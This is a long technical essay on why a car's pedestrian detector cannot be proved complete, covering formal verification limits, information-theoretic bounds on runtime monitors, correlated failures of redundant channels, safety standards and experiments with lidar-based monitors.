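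The ranges always contain the true value but are often too wide, because the calculation treats two quantities as independent when they depend on the same pixels. Suppose an object's true box measures 10 by 10, and the predicted box matches it except that its right edge may fall up to 2 short. The IoU is then between 0.8 and 1. A step-by-step calculation gives 80 to 100 for the area of the predicted box and 80 to 100 for the overlap. The union, which is 100 plus the first range minus the second, comes out as 80 to 120, and the IoU as 0.67 to 1.25. The tool therefore can't prove that the IoU stays above 0.7, although it does. *VerifIoU* (2024), which verifies single boxes around runways, reduces this error by bounding the IoU function as a whole.

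A more general remedy is to split the problem into cases, for instance by whether a neuron's input is positive or negative, and bound each case separately. This takes a lot of computation, because forty neurons whose inputs could have either sign can produce 2⁴⁰ cases, or about a trillion.

The 2026 competition included an object detector, a version of YOLOv2 with a much smaller main network and an input of 52 by 52 pixels, roughly 1/700 of a two-megapixel image. For each test image, the tool must prove that at least one of the network's 845 boxes still finds the object under every permitted change. The competition allows at most six hours for the whole set of images, and the leading tools ran on a graphics processor with 24 GB of memory. The proof covers only the raw boxes, so it doesn't show that the right box survives non-maximum suppression.

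Ladner and colleagues report how much computing time such proofs take for image classifiers, which are simpler than detectors. The tool that won the competition had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 checks on small images, and it ran out of time on 2,994 of them. Those unfinished checks alone took about 35 days of computing on one machine, even though researchers had trained the networks to make such proofs possible. In one pair of networks, the wider one was slightly more accurate (85.4% against 83.5%), but the tool could prove the right answer for fewer images (60.3% against 66.0%) and timed out more than twice as often.

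The permitted changes are also tiny. In those two networks, each pixel could change by 2 brightness levels out of 255. Another task in the competition instead moves the camera by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. Such a proof is useful against sensor noise and small deliberate manipulations, but it doesn't cover a different pedestrian or the same pedestrian in the rain.

For full-size detectors, *ROSAR* (2024), a paper on finding objects in sonar images, calls formal verification infeasible in most cases with limited computing resources. In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) try to avoid the compute-intensive search by limiting how much a network's output can change when its input changes. If a network is 1-Lipschitz, changing the image by a distance of 0.3 changes the output by at most 0.3, so a raw score more than 0.3 above the threshold stays above it. They don't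 constrain the part of the detector that positions the boxes, and they test the resulting detector against attacks without certifying it. Matching boxes by IoU, positioning them and suppressing duplicates all make a guarantee for the complete detector difficult, and Lébé and colleagues say certified defences for detectors are at an early stage.

### When sensor data look the same with and without a pedestrian

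A better network or a faster tool won't help if the sensor data don't contain the information. Let P₁ be the distribution of everything a monitor receives when a pedestrian is present and the detector has missed them, and P₀ the distribution when nobody is there. A monitor raises an alarm for some set A of readings, so its recall is P₁(A) and its false-alarm rate is P₀(A). The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set:

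TV = max over all sets A of |P₁(A) − P₀(A)|

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Since the monitor's alarm set is one of the sets in this comparison,

recall − false-alarm rate ≤ TV.

This holds for every monitor, including one that decides some cases at random. If fog lowers the distance to 0.6, a monitor with 99% recall must have a false-alarm rate of at least 39%.

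The real figure can be much worse. Suppose a monitor in fog can use only the number of lidar returns from the place where a pedestrian might be standing:

| Lidar returns | Nobody there | Missed pedestrian there |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 10% |
| Few | 25% | 35% |
| Many | 5% | 55% |

The distance here is 0.6. A monitor that raises an alarm for few or many returns has 90% recall and a 30% false-alarm rate. To reach 99% recall, it must also raise an alarm in nine out of ten cases with no returns, because pedestrians and empty road produce the same data in those cases. This raises its false-alarm rate to 93%. Ranking the cases by the number of returns still gives an AUROC of 0.86 (counting ties as half), which looks respectable.

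Processing the data cannot increase the distance between the two situations. An introspection monitor reads activations that the detector computed from the sensor data, so it can't separate the situations better than the best possible monitor of the raw data could. Adding another sensor can increase the distance. If camera and radar each have a distance of 0.6, and their readings are independent of each other in both situations, the combined distance can reach 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. Even then, a monitor with 99% recall has a false alarm rate of at least 15%. More frames may also add information, but the same fog affects all of them, and the car gets closer to the pedestrian while it collects them.

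Nobody knows the actual distance for a given road in a given fog. Apart from sampling error, a monitor with 90% recall and a 20% false alarm rate shows that the distance is at least 0.7. But a poor monitor doesn't show that the distance is small, because a better one might exist. The inequality therefore sets a firm limit only once the overlap is known.

### Learning to recognise the unfamiliar

Some monitors raise an alarm for any unfamiliar input. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang and colleagues (2022) asked when an algorithm can learn to do this from familiar data alone. They call the task learnable if, with enough familiar examples, some algorithm comes arbitrarily close to the best result that its class of models allows, whichever unfamiliar data turn up later. They proved that this requires, roughly, that a single model can do as well as possible on both familiar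 and unfamiliar data.

Detecting unfamiliar images can be impossible when they overlap with familiar ones. For example, a familiar image of an empty road in dense fog may be identical to one in which the fog hides an overturned trailer, so no model can accept the first and reject the second. Fang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can reliably separate familiar from unfamiliar data if the unfamiliar data may follow any distribution.

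Ruling out overlap between familiar and unfamiliar data isn't enough, in general, to make detection learnable. Learning still provably fails if the models have limited complexity, as a network of fixed size does, but can classify infinitely many different inputs as familiar. Loosely speaking, such a model has to classify whole regions of inputs as familiar, and the unfamiliar data may lie in gaps within those regions.

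OOD detection is provably learnable in some narrower settings. For example, it is learnable if the familiar data come from one of a finite number of distributions and, for each of these, a single model can come close to the best result both on the familiar data and on every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany it. To apply this result on a road, engineers would have to limit in advance the kinds of new objects and surroundings the car can meet, which they can't do with any confidence for objects that don't exist yet, such as a scooter nobody has designed.

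These are worst-case theorems, so a monitor could still recognise most of the unfamiliar inputs that occur in practice. They also concern unfamiliar inputs to classifiers, not objects that a detector misses.

### How much redundancy it takes to identify a fault

Second-source monitors have a different limit. Antonante and colleagues describe a perception system by its possible failure modes, such as "the lidar detector missed an object", and by tests that compare the outputs of its parts. The list of pass-or-fail results is the syndrome. A system is κ-diagnosable if the syndrome always identifies the faults, provided that no more than κ of them occur. Drawing on earlier work on multiprocessor computers, Antonante and colleagues show that a system is κ-diagnosable exactly when no two different sets of up to κ faults can produce the same syndrome.

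Suppose a camera, a lidar and a radar each produce a list of objects, three tests compare the lists in pairs, and a pedestrian is standing on the road.

| Who misses the pedestrian | Camera and lidar | Camera and radar | Lidar and radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar only | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |
| Camera and lidar | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |
| All three | Agree | Agree | Agree |

The syndrome is the same whether the radar alone misses the pedestrian or the radar alone finds them. One of the algorithms that Antonante and colleagues propose looks for the smallest set of faults that explains the syndrome, so it would identify the radar as faulty in both cases. When all three miss the pedestrian, the syndrome is the same as when there are no faults.

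Suppose each test compares two outputs and is unreliable only when both are wrong. Identifying up to κ faults (κ-diagnosability) then requires κ ≤ (N − 1)/2, where N is the number of failure modes. With one failure mode per source, identifying one fault takes at least three sources, and identifying two takes at least five. Each source must also take part in at least κ tests. Comparing results over time can increase the number of faults that can be identified, and never reduces it.

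Raising an alarm is easier than identifying the fault. If camera and lidar both miss the pedestrian, two tests still fail, and the car can slow down without knowing which sensor is right. The dangerous case is when all the sources miss the same object, perhaps because of fog or similar training data. Errors can also cancel out if a test is crude. In the simulator study by Antonante and colleagues, some monitors gave enough warning to stop before a collision, but the test for missed objects compares only the number of objects in the two lists. If one list lacks a pedestrian but contains a phantom object, the numbers match, and a separate test of positions has to catch the error.

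The framework assumes that the designer knows the failure modes. Antonante and colleagues remark that this isn't restrictive, since the designer can always add an "unknown failure mode" to the list. That seems too optimistic, because identifying an unknown fault still takes a test that responds to it, even when it is on the list.

Real tests sometimes give wrong results at random, so the same paper also derives a statistical bound. It counts a mistake whenever the monitor wrongly marks a failure mode as present or absent. With N failure modes, n labelled samples and confidence 1 − δ,

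expected mistakes per case ≤ average mistakes per sample + N √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

For 6 failure modes, 10,000 samples and 95% confidence, the margin is 6 × √(3.69/20,000) ≈ 0.08. A monitor that averaged 0.02 mistakes per sample in the test should average no more than about 0.10 in use. This is a loose limit for a safety function, because at ten samples a second, a margin of 0.08 allows nearly one extra mistake every second. Reducing the margin to 0.01 takes about 664,000 samples.

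The bound also assumes that the samples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Consecutive frames aren't independent. With the correlation assumed in the previous section, 10,000 frames count as only about 330 independent samples, which raises the margin to 0.45.

"Identically distributed" means that future cases come from the same distribution as the samples, which rules out conditions that the sampling excluded. Suppose the engineers collected all their samples by day, but 5% of later driving takes place at night, when the monitor gets all six failure modes wrong. The average number of mistakes rises by about 0.3, nearly four times the margin, and no daytime sample could have revealed this. The bound still holds if a rare condition is missing from the samples by chance, because that condition will also be rare in use, but a condition that is missing because nobody drove in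 it may be common.

### Impossible, infeasible or not yet done

People who say that nobody can prove a detector safe may mean that such a proof is impossible, that it would take too long, or just that nobody has done so. The evidence for these claims differs.

Each impossibility result depends on assumptions. If the same data can occur with and without a pedestrian, no monitor using only those data can catch every miss without false alarms, whatever its algorithm. Comparing three sources cannot guarantee that two faults will be identified, and learning from familiar data alone cannot guarantee that a monitor will reject every unfamiliar input. Engineers can avoid these limits only by changing the assumptions, for example by adding a sensor or claiming a weaker guarantee.

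Driving billions of test miles is infeasible, and checking every case in a large network is currently infeasible too. The general verification problem is NP-complete, which means roughly that no known method is fast on all instances, though some instances may be easy. Kaulen and colleagues describe a task with a classifier of 138 million parameters, where the permitted changes range from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. A tool may manage the single-pixel case long before it can handle changes to every value. In late 2022, Hashemi, Křetínskỳ and colleagues wrote in *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks* that verifying networks of realistic industrial size was "not within sight". That judgement was about the tools of the time, and better tools could overturn it.

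Other gaps are unfinished work. *VerifIoU* leaves non-maximum suppression and the YOLO family of detectors to future research, and no theorem rules out verifying them. No theorem rules out a formal definition of a pedestrian in sensor data either, though it is hard to see how anyone would write one for all weather, clothing and places. So "infeasible" is about the right word for a proof that a detector finds every safety-relevant object, since "impossible" is justified only where the sensors don't supply enough information.

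### Guarantees with conditions attached

Conformal prediction provides a guarantee without requiring a definition of a pedestrian or any analysis of the network. It needs a calibration set of labelled cases and assumes that the next case is exchangeable with them, meaning that all orderings of the cases, including the new one, are equally likely.

Suppose engineers have 999 labelled pedestrians from separate scenes. For each one, they record the highest score among the detector's matching boxes, then set the threshold just below the tenth-lowest of these scores. A new pedestrian's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so the chance that it falls below the tenth-lowest is at most 10/1,000, or 1%. If ten or more of the 999 have no matching box at all, no threshold can provide this guarantee. Papers such as *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*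 (2025) develop this approach for object detectors.

The 1% miss rate is an average over all pedestrians, so the detector could still miss every pedestrian in a rare condition. Limiting misses to one in a million takes about a million calibration pedestrians. Exchangeability also fails when conditions change, as it did when Taylor and colleagues applied a clear-day threshold at night.

Engineers can calibrate a monitor in the same way. Hashemi and colleagues count how many activations in a detector fall outside their usual range, then compare the count with those for 100 calibration images from Cityscapes, the street scenes on which the detector was trained. The monitor raises an alarm if fewer than about 5% of the calibration images have as high a count. This keeps alarms to roughly 5% of further images from the same source, but it guarantees nothing about recall. They also tried 100 images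 from KITTI, another set of recordings from a German city. Every one had a higher count than all the calibration images, so the monitor would raise an alarm for each of them, whether or not the detector had missed anything.

Other guarantees are also conditional. If at most one of three sources is wrong, comparing them in pairs can identify it. If an obstacle returns enough lidar points from above the road, a verifiable geometric algorithm can flag it. Someone still has to establish that these conditions hold in each driving situation, and a car can check some of them as it drives. Antonante and colleagues point to algorithms for aligning lidar scans that supply a certificate with each result, so that a monitor can detect when the algorithm has failed to find the best alignment. Such a certificate is possible because "best alignment" has an exact mathematical definition. For a missed pedestrian,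 the car would have to check something less direct, such as whether the lidar still receives returns from the road surface at the car's stopping distance.

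## The argument for checking at runtime instead of proving in advance

If nobody can prove beforehand that a detector finds every safety-relevant object, engineers can still try to catch its misses as they happen. The argument for doing so has five premises:

1. Nobody can show in advance that the detector is right on all inputs.
2. A monitor needs to judge only the current input.
3. Checking an answer is easier than producing it.
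4. The monitor fails on different inputs from the detector.
5. The car can do something safe after an alarm.

The statistics and the limits of verification support the claim about proof in advance. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) add in their survey of monitors, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, that engineers can't trace why a network produced an output. The other four claims are more doubtful.

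### One scene at a time

A monitor receives only the current frame and the detector's list of objects for that frame, which reduces its computing work but not the evidence that engineers need before they can trust it. Because they don't know which scene will come next, they can't promise that the monitor will catch the next miss unless they know how it behaves in every scene that might come, which is the same problem they had with the detector.

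The monitor has one advantage, which is that it can raise an alarm whenever the data are unclear, while the detector has to output a list of objects. Engineers therefore need to show only that the list is complete whenever there is no alarm, not that every alarm is justified. For example, a monitor can raise an alarm whenever the lidar gets no returns from the road at the stopping distance, without identifying whether fog, a hill or a lorry is the cause. The drawback is false alarms, and in thick fog such a monitor might raise an alarm constantly.

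### Checking an answer and producing it

Some answers are easier to check than to find. Finding the two factors of 8,051 takes a search, but anyone given 83 and 97 can confirm them with one multiplication. Checking a detected object is somewhat similar, because the monitor can look where the detector drew a box. A missed object has no box, so the monitor has to search the whole scene, as the detector did.

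The usual reply is that the monitor can answer a simpler question, namely whether anything at all is in the way. Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving*, describe a monitor that divides the ground around the car into cells and uses lidar points to estimate the probability P(ζ) that something occupies the cell at position ζ. The conflict at that position is

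κ(ζ) = P(ζ) if no listed object covers ζ, and 0 otherwise.

The monitor reports a miss if κ(ζ) exceeds a threshold. It has to discard points from the road surface and from things the car can pass under, and a mistake at this step could also discard points from a real obstacle, such as a tyre lying flat.

This group at Intel Labs concedes that a monitor simpler than the system it checks can detect only some of that system's errors. A simple rule can also be too cautious. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a factory robot that must not hit people, where it is enough to compare the robot's braking distance with the distance to anything its laser senses. But on a road, a car may have to stop for a pedestrian and only slow down slightly for a moving vehicle, and a simple laser signal doesn't distinguish them. A car that stopped for everything it sensed would hardly be usable. A camera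 image contains enough information to tell them apart, but doing so takes another neural network, which is no easier to verify than the detector. So checking is easier than detecting mainly when the monitor doesn't have to identify the obstacle.

### Two channels that each miss 1 object in 100

The most important premise is that the monitor and the detector fail on different inputs. Suppose a camera detector and a lidar monitor each miss 1 object in 100. An object goes undetected only if both miss it. If their failures are independent, this happens to 1 object in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01).

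In general, if the two channels miss an object with probabilities p and q, and r is the correlation between their misses,

P(both) = pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

With r = 0.1, the second term is 0.1 × 0.0099 = 0.00099, so about 11 objects in 10,000 get past both. A correlation that looks small has made joint misses eleven times as common. When the two miss rates are equal, the monitor's recall on the detector's misses works out as (1 − q)(1 − r):

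| Correlation between misses | Joint misses per 10,000 objects | Monitor's recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 11 | 89% |
| 0.25 | 26 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 60 | 40% |
| 1 | 100 | 0% |

Correlation between the channels' misses increases the joint miss rate by a larger factor as the channels get better. If two channels each miss 1 object in 1,000, they would both miss one object in a million if their misses were independent, but about 101 in a million if the correlation were 0.1.

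Two channels can have correlated misses without sharing any parts, because the same conditions can be hard for both. Suppose 10% of objects appear on rainy nights, and each channel misses one in ten of those and none of the others. Each then misses 1 object in 100 overall. Even if the channels fail independently of each other on rainy nights, both miss 1 in 100 of the objects that appear then, which is 1 in 1,000 of all objects. This is ten times the rate given by multiplying their overall miss rates.

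### Programs written separately that fail together

Software engineers faced this problem long before self-driving cars. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently.

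Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million more tests and checked the results against a reference program that had already been tested on several million cases. Six of the students' programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were correct on more than 99.9% of the tests.

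Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. One program failed 323 times. Another, written at the other university, failed 936 times, including on all 323 tests that the first program failed. If engineers had used the second program to check the first, it would have been wrong every time the first was. A comparison can reveal that programs have failed if their wrong answers differ, but it can't reveal that two channels have missed the same pedestrian, because both give the same wrong answer.

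The shared faults were mostly subtle. A program can check whether three points lie on a line by calculating the angle between them, but more than one student remembered that the angle may be 0 degrees and forgot that it may also be 180. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when the numbers have limited precision. About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs. The students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the task had been hardest.

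Knight and Leveson concluded that using several versions may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that the method is useless. They had tested only one application, the programs were at most 1,004 lines long, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Some proponents of N-version programming attacked the work, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli (1991) reported in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that later experiments confirmed the conclusion.

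### Redundant networks and the amount of test data

Neural networks have no human author who forgets a case, but different networks may still make errors on the same images. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) examined this in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* because redundancy might solve the testing problem. They first estimated how many labelled camera frames a direct test of perception would need, starting from Germany's 2019 rate of about one road death per 250 million km.

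| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Distance per fatal accident | 250 million km | 2.5 billion km |
| Distance between labelled frames | 10 m | 1 m |
| Factor for statistical confidence | 3 | 9.2 |
| Factor for being safer than human drivers | 10 | 100 |
| Share of the acceptable risk left to perception | 1/2 | 1/10 |
| Frames needed | 1.5 trillion | 23,000 trillion |
| Labelling cost per frame | €0.78 | €22.50 |
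| Total labelling cost | €1.2 trillion | €518,000 trillion |

Gottschalk and colleagues acknowledge that several of these factors are guesses. (Their text gives the highest cost as 51,800 trillion euros, but their table and the multiplication both give ten times that.) Even the low estimate is a third of Germany's 2019 economic output of 3.5 trillion euros.

Two independent channels would greatly reduce the amount of labelled driving needed. In the low estimate, perception can be allowed to cause at most one fatal accident in 5 billion km. If the car fails only when both channels fail in the same kilometre, each channel can be allowed to fail once in about 71,000 km, because 71,000 squared is roughly 5 billion. Showing that a channel meets this rate takes about 261,000 km of labelled driving, so the two together need 52 million frames instead of 1.5 trillion. With three independent channels,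 the total falls to 1.5 million frames, which a large company could probably afford to label.

The saving nearly disappears if the channels are even slightly correlated. For small and equal failure rates, the formula for joint misses becomes

P(both) ≈ r p + p².

With r = 0.01, the first term is far larger than the second, so the required data shrink by a factor of at most about 100, instead of nearly 29,000. Gottschalk and colleagues arrive at 36.9 billion frames after allowing for separate test sets and the stricter confidence that each channel then needs.

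To get the full benefit, engineers would have to show that the correlation is no larger than about 1 in 71,000. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that this takes roughly z²/p_tol trials, where p_tol is the maximum failure rate allowed for the whole system and z depends on the chosen confidence level. Testing the whole system directly would take about as much driving, so in this approach engineers can't use independence to avoid the large test without first running one of similar size.

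They also measured the correlation for small image classifiers. When two networks were trained on the same images of handwritten letters, their errors had a correlation of 0.71. Giving them different architectures or starting weights barely changed this, but training each on a separate half of the images reduced it to about 0.58. For small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, the correlation was 0.73 with the same training images and about 0.65 with separate halves.

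Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the images into eight groups by uncertainty and found that the networks' errors were most strongly correlated in the most certain group, where the correlation was close to 1. Some of those images may have been mislabelled. But if the pattern holds for object detectors, a second network would be least useful for catching confident errors, which are also the hardest to recognise from a detector's own scores.

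Training the networks to make different errors helped only a little. A penalty for shared errors pushed the correlation on letters below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from more than 91% to about 72%. A milder penalty left the correlation at around 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy from 93.5% to almost 94.5%.

Varying the data helped more than varying the networks. In another test, five networks classified three-dimensional digits, each from a different angle, and the average correlation was about 0.25. Individual networks were right 70 to 82% of the time, and at least one of the five was right 97% of the time. Gottschalk and colleagues still expect correlations like these to reduce the test data needed by at most a factor of ten.

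It is uncertain how far this result carries over to a car. The experiment used toy images, and the networks had to name an object that was always there, while a detector can miss an object altogether. Camera, lidar and radar also differ more than five views of a digit do, so their errors may well be less correlated. But an error rate of 20 or 30% is far higher than a usable detector's, and the correlation may change when errors become rare. The experiment does show that separate training is a poor reason to assume errors are independent, and that adding a second source of data is better than adding a second network that reads the same images.

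### A better driver with a less useful monitor

If engineers can't assume independence, they could measure what fraction of dangerous situations the monitor catches. As Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) explain in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, a monitor that prevents 90% of the accidents the driving system would cause alone leaves the car with a tenth as many. Measuring the driving system's accident rate and the fraction the monitor prevents separately takes much less testing than measuring the final accident rate. But the calculation would be wrong if retraining the driving system changed the 90%.

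Terrosi and colleagues tested this in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. One neural network, the controller, handled everything from perception to steering and braking, and they saved five versions of it at successive stages of training. The monitor applied fixed rules to lidar data, which the controller did not use, and braked when the car came too close to an obstacle. Each version drove 150 routes at four levels of traffic with four random variations, for a total of 2,400 trips. When a trip ended in a crash, they replayed it and allowed the monitor to brake in the last two seconds.

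| | Version 2 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary traffic** | | |
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Share of those crashes that the monitor prevented | 76% | 57% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| **Twice as many vehicles** | | |
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of those crashes that the monitor prevented | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.173 | 0.204 |

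In ordinary traffic, further training reduced crashes by 42% when the controller drove alone, but the car with the monitor crashed slightly more often than before. With twice as many vehicles, the controller alone had 26% fewer crashes and the car with the monitor had 18% more. Assuming that the monitor worked as well with version 5 of the controller as with version 2, the predicted rate across all four levels of traffic was 0.107 crashes per km, but the actual rate was 0.174.

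Retraining a detector can reduce the number of objects it misses but increase the number that both it and the monitor miss. Suppose a detector misses 80 tall objects, all of which a lidar monitor catches, and 20 low ones, none of which the monitor catches. The monitor's recall is 80%. Retraining then removes 60 of the misses of tall objects but adds 5 new misses of low ones. The detector now misses 45 objects instead of 100, but the monitor fails to catch 25 of them, up from 20, and the monitor's recall falls to 44%.

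The simulated car drove very badly, crashing every few kilometres, and Terrosi and colleagues say that their numbers don't generalise to real vehicles. Training also helped over the whole period, starting from a crash rate of 0.228 per km for version 1 with the monitor in ordinary traffic. But they wanted to show that the effect can occur, and one example is enough for that. They recommend testing the controller and monitor together after every change. They also ask whether using the monitor's alarms to train the controller would make the problem worse. This seems quite likely, because the controller would then mostly learn to avoid the situations that the monitor already handles.

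### Who checks the monitor?

The claim that nobody can show correctness in advance also applies to a monitor that learned its task from data. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) describes one such monitor, which receives the same inputs as the model it checks and is trained to predict the risk of an error. If engineers distrust the first model because it might fail on unfamiliar data, they have the same reason to distrust the monitor and any third model added to check it.

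The usual solution is a monitor simple enough for engineers to verify. A few hundred lines of geometry code have an exact specification, which a neural network that detects pedestrians lacks. For the Intel grid monitor, Buerkle and colleagues derive the smallest error in an object's position that the monitor is guaranteed to detect, and nobody can give a comparable figure for a typical neural network. Leaving out measurement uncertainty, this error is √2 times the sum of the cell size and a safety margin, or about 42 cm with 20 cm cells and a 10 cm margin.

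But verified rules can still miss a lot, because a proof that a program follows its rules doesn't show that the rules are good enough for the road. The lidar monitor that Terrosi and colleagues used contained no machine learning, and it failed to prevent between 24% and 46% of the crashes, depending on the traffic and the controller. It didn't detect some obstacles, and in other cases it braked but the car still crashed.

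So engineers can establish that a simple monitor does what its designers intended, but they still have to test how many of the detector's misses it catches, which depends on the objects, the weather and the detector. This is somewhat easier than testing the detector alone, because a monitor that catches 90% of misses is useful, while a detector that finds only 90% of pedestrians is not. The group at Intel leaves open whether anyone can build channels that are both different enough and equally good, and notes that the weakest channel often determines how the whole system behaves.

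### What the car can do after an alarm

The argument also depends on having a safe response when a check fails. Knight and Leveson mention two early systems that had one. Swedish State Railways ran two signal-control programs around Gothenburg, and if they disagreed, the signals turned red. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings. If their outputs differed by too much for too long, the system disconnected itself, and the crew could still fly and land using backup procedures.

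A car on a motorway has no equivalent of the red signal. Sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision, which Terrosi and colleagues say is frequent in road tests of some autonomous vehicles. Their simulation left out such collisions, so their monitor could prevent crashes but not cause them. They add that a controller may learn bold manoeuvres that it would complete safely if the monitor didn't brake partway through.

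This is worse because misses are rare. Suppose the detector misses a safety-relevant object in one driving situation in 100,000, and the monitor has 90% recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In 100,000 situations, it will raise about 100 false alarms and, on average, 0.9 justified ones. The car therefore has to be able to carry out its fallback unnecessarily about 111 times for every justified alarm.

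False alarms are easier to accept if the fallback is mild, such as slowing down. With a delay of 0.5 s and braking at 6 m/s², a car that slows from 100 to 80 km/h reduces its stopping distance from about 78 m to 52 m. It also gains time for another look and is less likely to surprise the drivers behind it. This works only if the alarm comes early. If the object is 20 m ahead, the car can only brake hard or swerve, and a false alarm can then be dangerous.

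### What standards ask for instead of proof

No safety standard for automated driving requires a proof that the detector finds every object. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), requires the absence of "unreasonable risk" from functional insufficiencies, which are weaknesses in a system's specification or performance.

The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. For known hazardous scenarios, the developer changes the design, restricts where the car may drive or adds a safeguard, then tests whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A monitor can be one of these safeguards, and engineers can measure what it contributes. For unknown hazardous scenarios, the developer has to search for them with test drives, simulation and analysis, then argue that few enough remain. A monitor may help with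 those too, but tests can't measure its recall in scenarios that nobody has found.

The ISO standard also includes clauses on evaluating residual risk, deciding whether to release a system and observing it in operation. The 2022 edition is still the current one. ISO registered a revision at the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026, so a new edition probably won't appear soon.

ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification that ISO published in December 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It asks developers to set safety requirements for the AI component and its data, and to support an argument that the component meets them. It is harder to choose which safety metrics to measure and which values to accept. Bondavalli (2024) lists both questions in slides on the specification from before its publication. For a monitor, the metrics would include its recall on misses and its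 false-alarm rate for each detector it is meant to check.

The American standard UL 4600, whose third edition appeared in 2023, relies on a safety case, a structured argument that breaks a claim such as "the car is acceptably safe in this city" into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. The company has to justify its own criteria, because the standard doesn't set a required number of test miles or a maximum miss rate. An independent assessor examines the argument.

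UL 4600 also calls for the company to keep checking its claims after release, using safety performance indicators. If the safety case assumes that the detector and monitor together overlook at most one pedestrian in a million, the company might count how often a pedestrian first appears in the object list inside the stopping distance. Too many such cases would mean that the assumption is wrong, even if nobody was hurt. This monitoring relies on weeks of data from a fleet, so it can't prevent an imminent collision. It can reveal false premises in the safety case, including the premise that a monitor works as well with the newly trained detector as it did with the old one.

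## Experiments with monitors that use a second source of data

Engineers can test a monitor directly by running it alongside a detector on recordings with labelled objects and counting the objects that both miss. Buerkle and colleagues at Intel Labs did this in 2022 and published the counts for every setting they tried.

### From lidar points to an alarm

The monitor first has to separate lidar points on obstacles from points on things the car can drive over or under, such as speed bumps and bridges.

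The monitor starts by arranging the lidar points as two images. A lidar fires a stack of lasers in each direction as it turns, so each measurement has a row for its laser and a column for its direction. One image stores the height of each point and the other stores its distance. If two points fall on the same pixel, the monitor keeps the nearer one so that noise can't make an obstacle seem farther away than it is.

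Next, a slope rule compares neighbouring points, working upwards from the bottom row, where the lasers hit the road just ahead of the car. A slope above 5° counts as the start of an obstacle, and the last point before it gives the height of the road. For example, if two neighbouring points lie 1 m apart and differ by 3 cm in height, the slope is about 2°, so the upper one is probably still road. If the next point is 10 cm farther out and 40 cm higher, the slope is 76°, so it counts as the start of an obstacle.

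Each point then gets an obstacle score. The score is 0 for points at road height and for points high enough for the car to pass underneath. It is 1 for points well above the road but below that clearance. For points in between, the score depends on the slope.

Two trained networks help with the ambiguous points. One is a simplified PointPillars, which divides a square of about 164 m around the car into cells of 32 cm and estimates how likely it is that an object occupies each cell. The other labels every pixel of the camera image as car, road, sky and so on, and the monitor projects the lidar points onto that image. If P_O is the obstacle score, P_N the score from the lidar network and P_S the score from the camera network, the monitor keeps a point if

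P_O > 0.9, or

P_O > 0.5 and at least one of these holds: P_N > 0.6; P_S > 0.9; P_N > 0.2 together with P_S > 0.7.

Neither network can delete a point with an obstacle score above 0.9, so a network's mistake can't hide a clear obstacle. Buerkle and colleagues call this "overlook prevention". But the same formula deletes every point that scores 0.5 or less, even if both networks classify it with full confidence as part of a person lying on the road. The slope rule alone therefore determines how low an object can be before the monitor misses it.

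The monitor places the remaining points in an occupancy grid, the map of cells described in the previous section, and checks for occupied cells that no listed object covers.

### Results on the Lyft recordings

The test used the same 3,046 nearby objects as the PointPillars measurements, from recorded drives published by the ride-hailing company Lyft. Buerkle and colleagues counted an object as found by the monitor if at least one occupied cell touched its labelled box. This rule is lenient but reasonable, because the monitor only has to detect that something is there.

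| System | Missed objects | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Slope rule alone, keeping scores above 0.9 | 15 | 41 |
| Slope rule alone, keeping scores above 0.5 | 4 | 539 |
| Complete monitor | 4 | 59 |
| PointPillars at threshold 0.5 | 90 | 9 |
| PointPillars at 0.5 with the monitor | 4 | 62 |
| PointPillars at threshold 0.1 | 18 | 224 |
| PointPillars at 0.1 with the monitor | 4 | 179 |

The two networks cut the slope rule's misses from 15 to 4 and added 18 false alarms, whereas a more sensitive slope rule also cut misses to 4 but added 498 false alarms. The design also limits the harm the networks can do. If both networks gave every point a score of 0, the monitor would fall back to 15 misses and 41 false alarms, and if they gave every point a score of 1, it would have 4 misses and 539 false alarms. No error by the networks could have pushed the monitor outside those ranges on these recordings.

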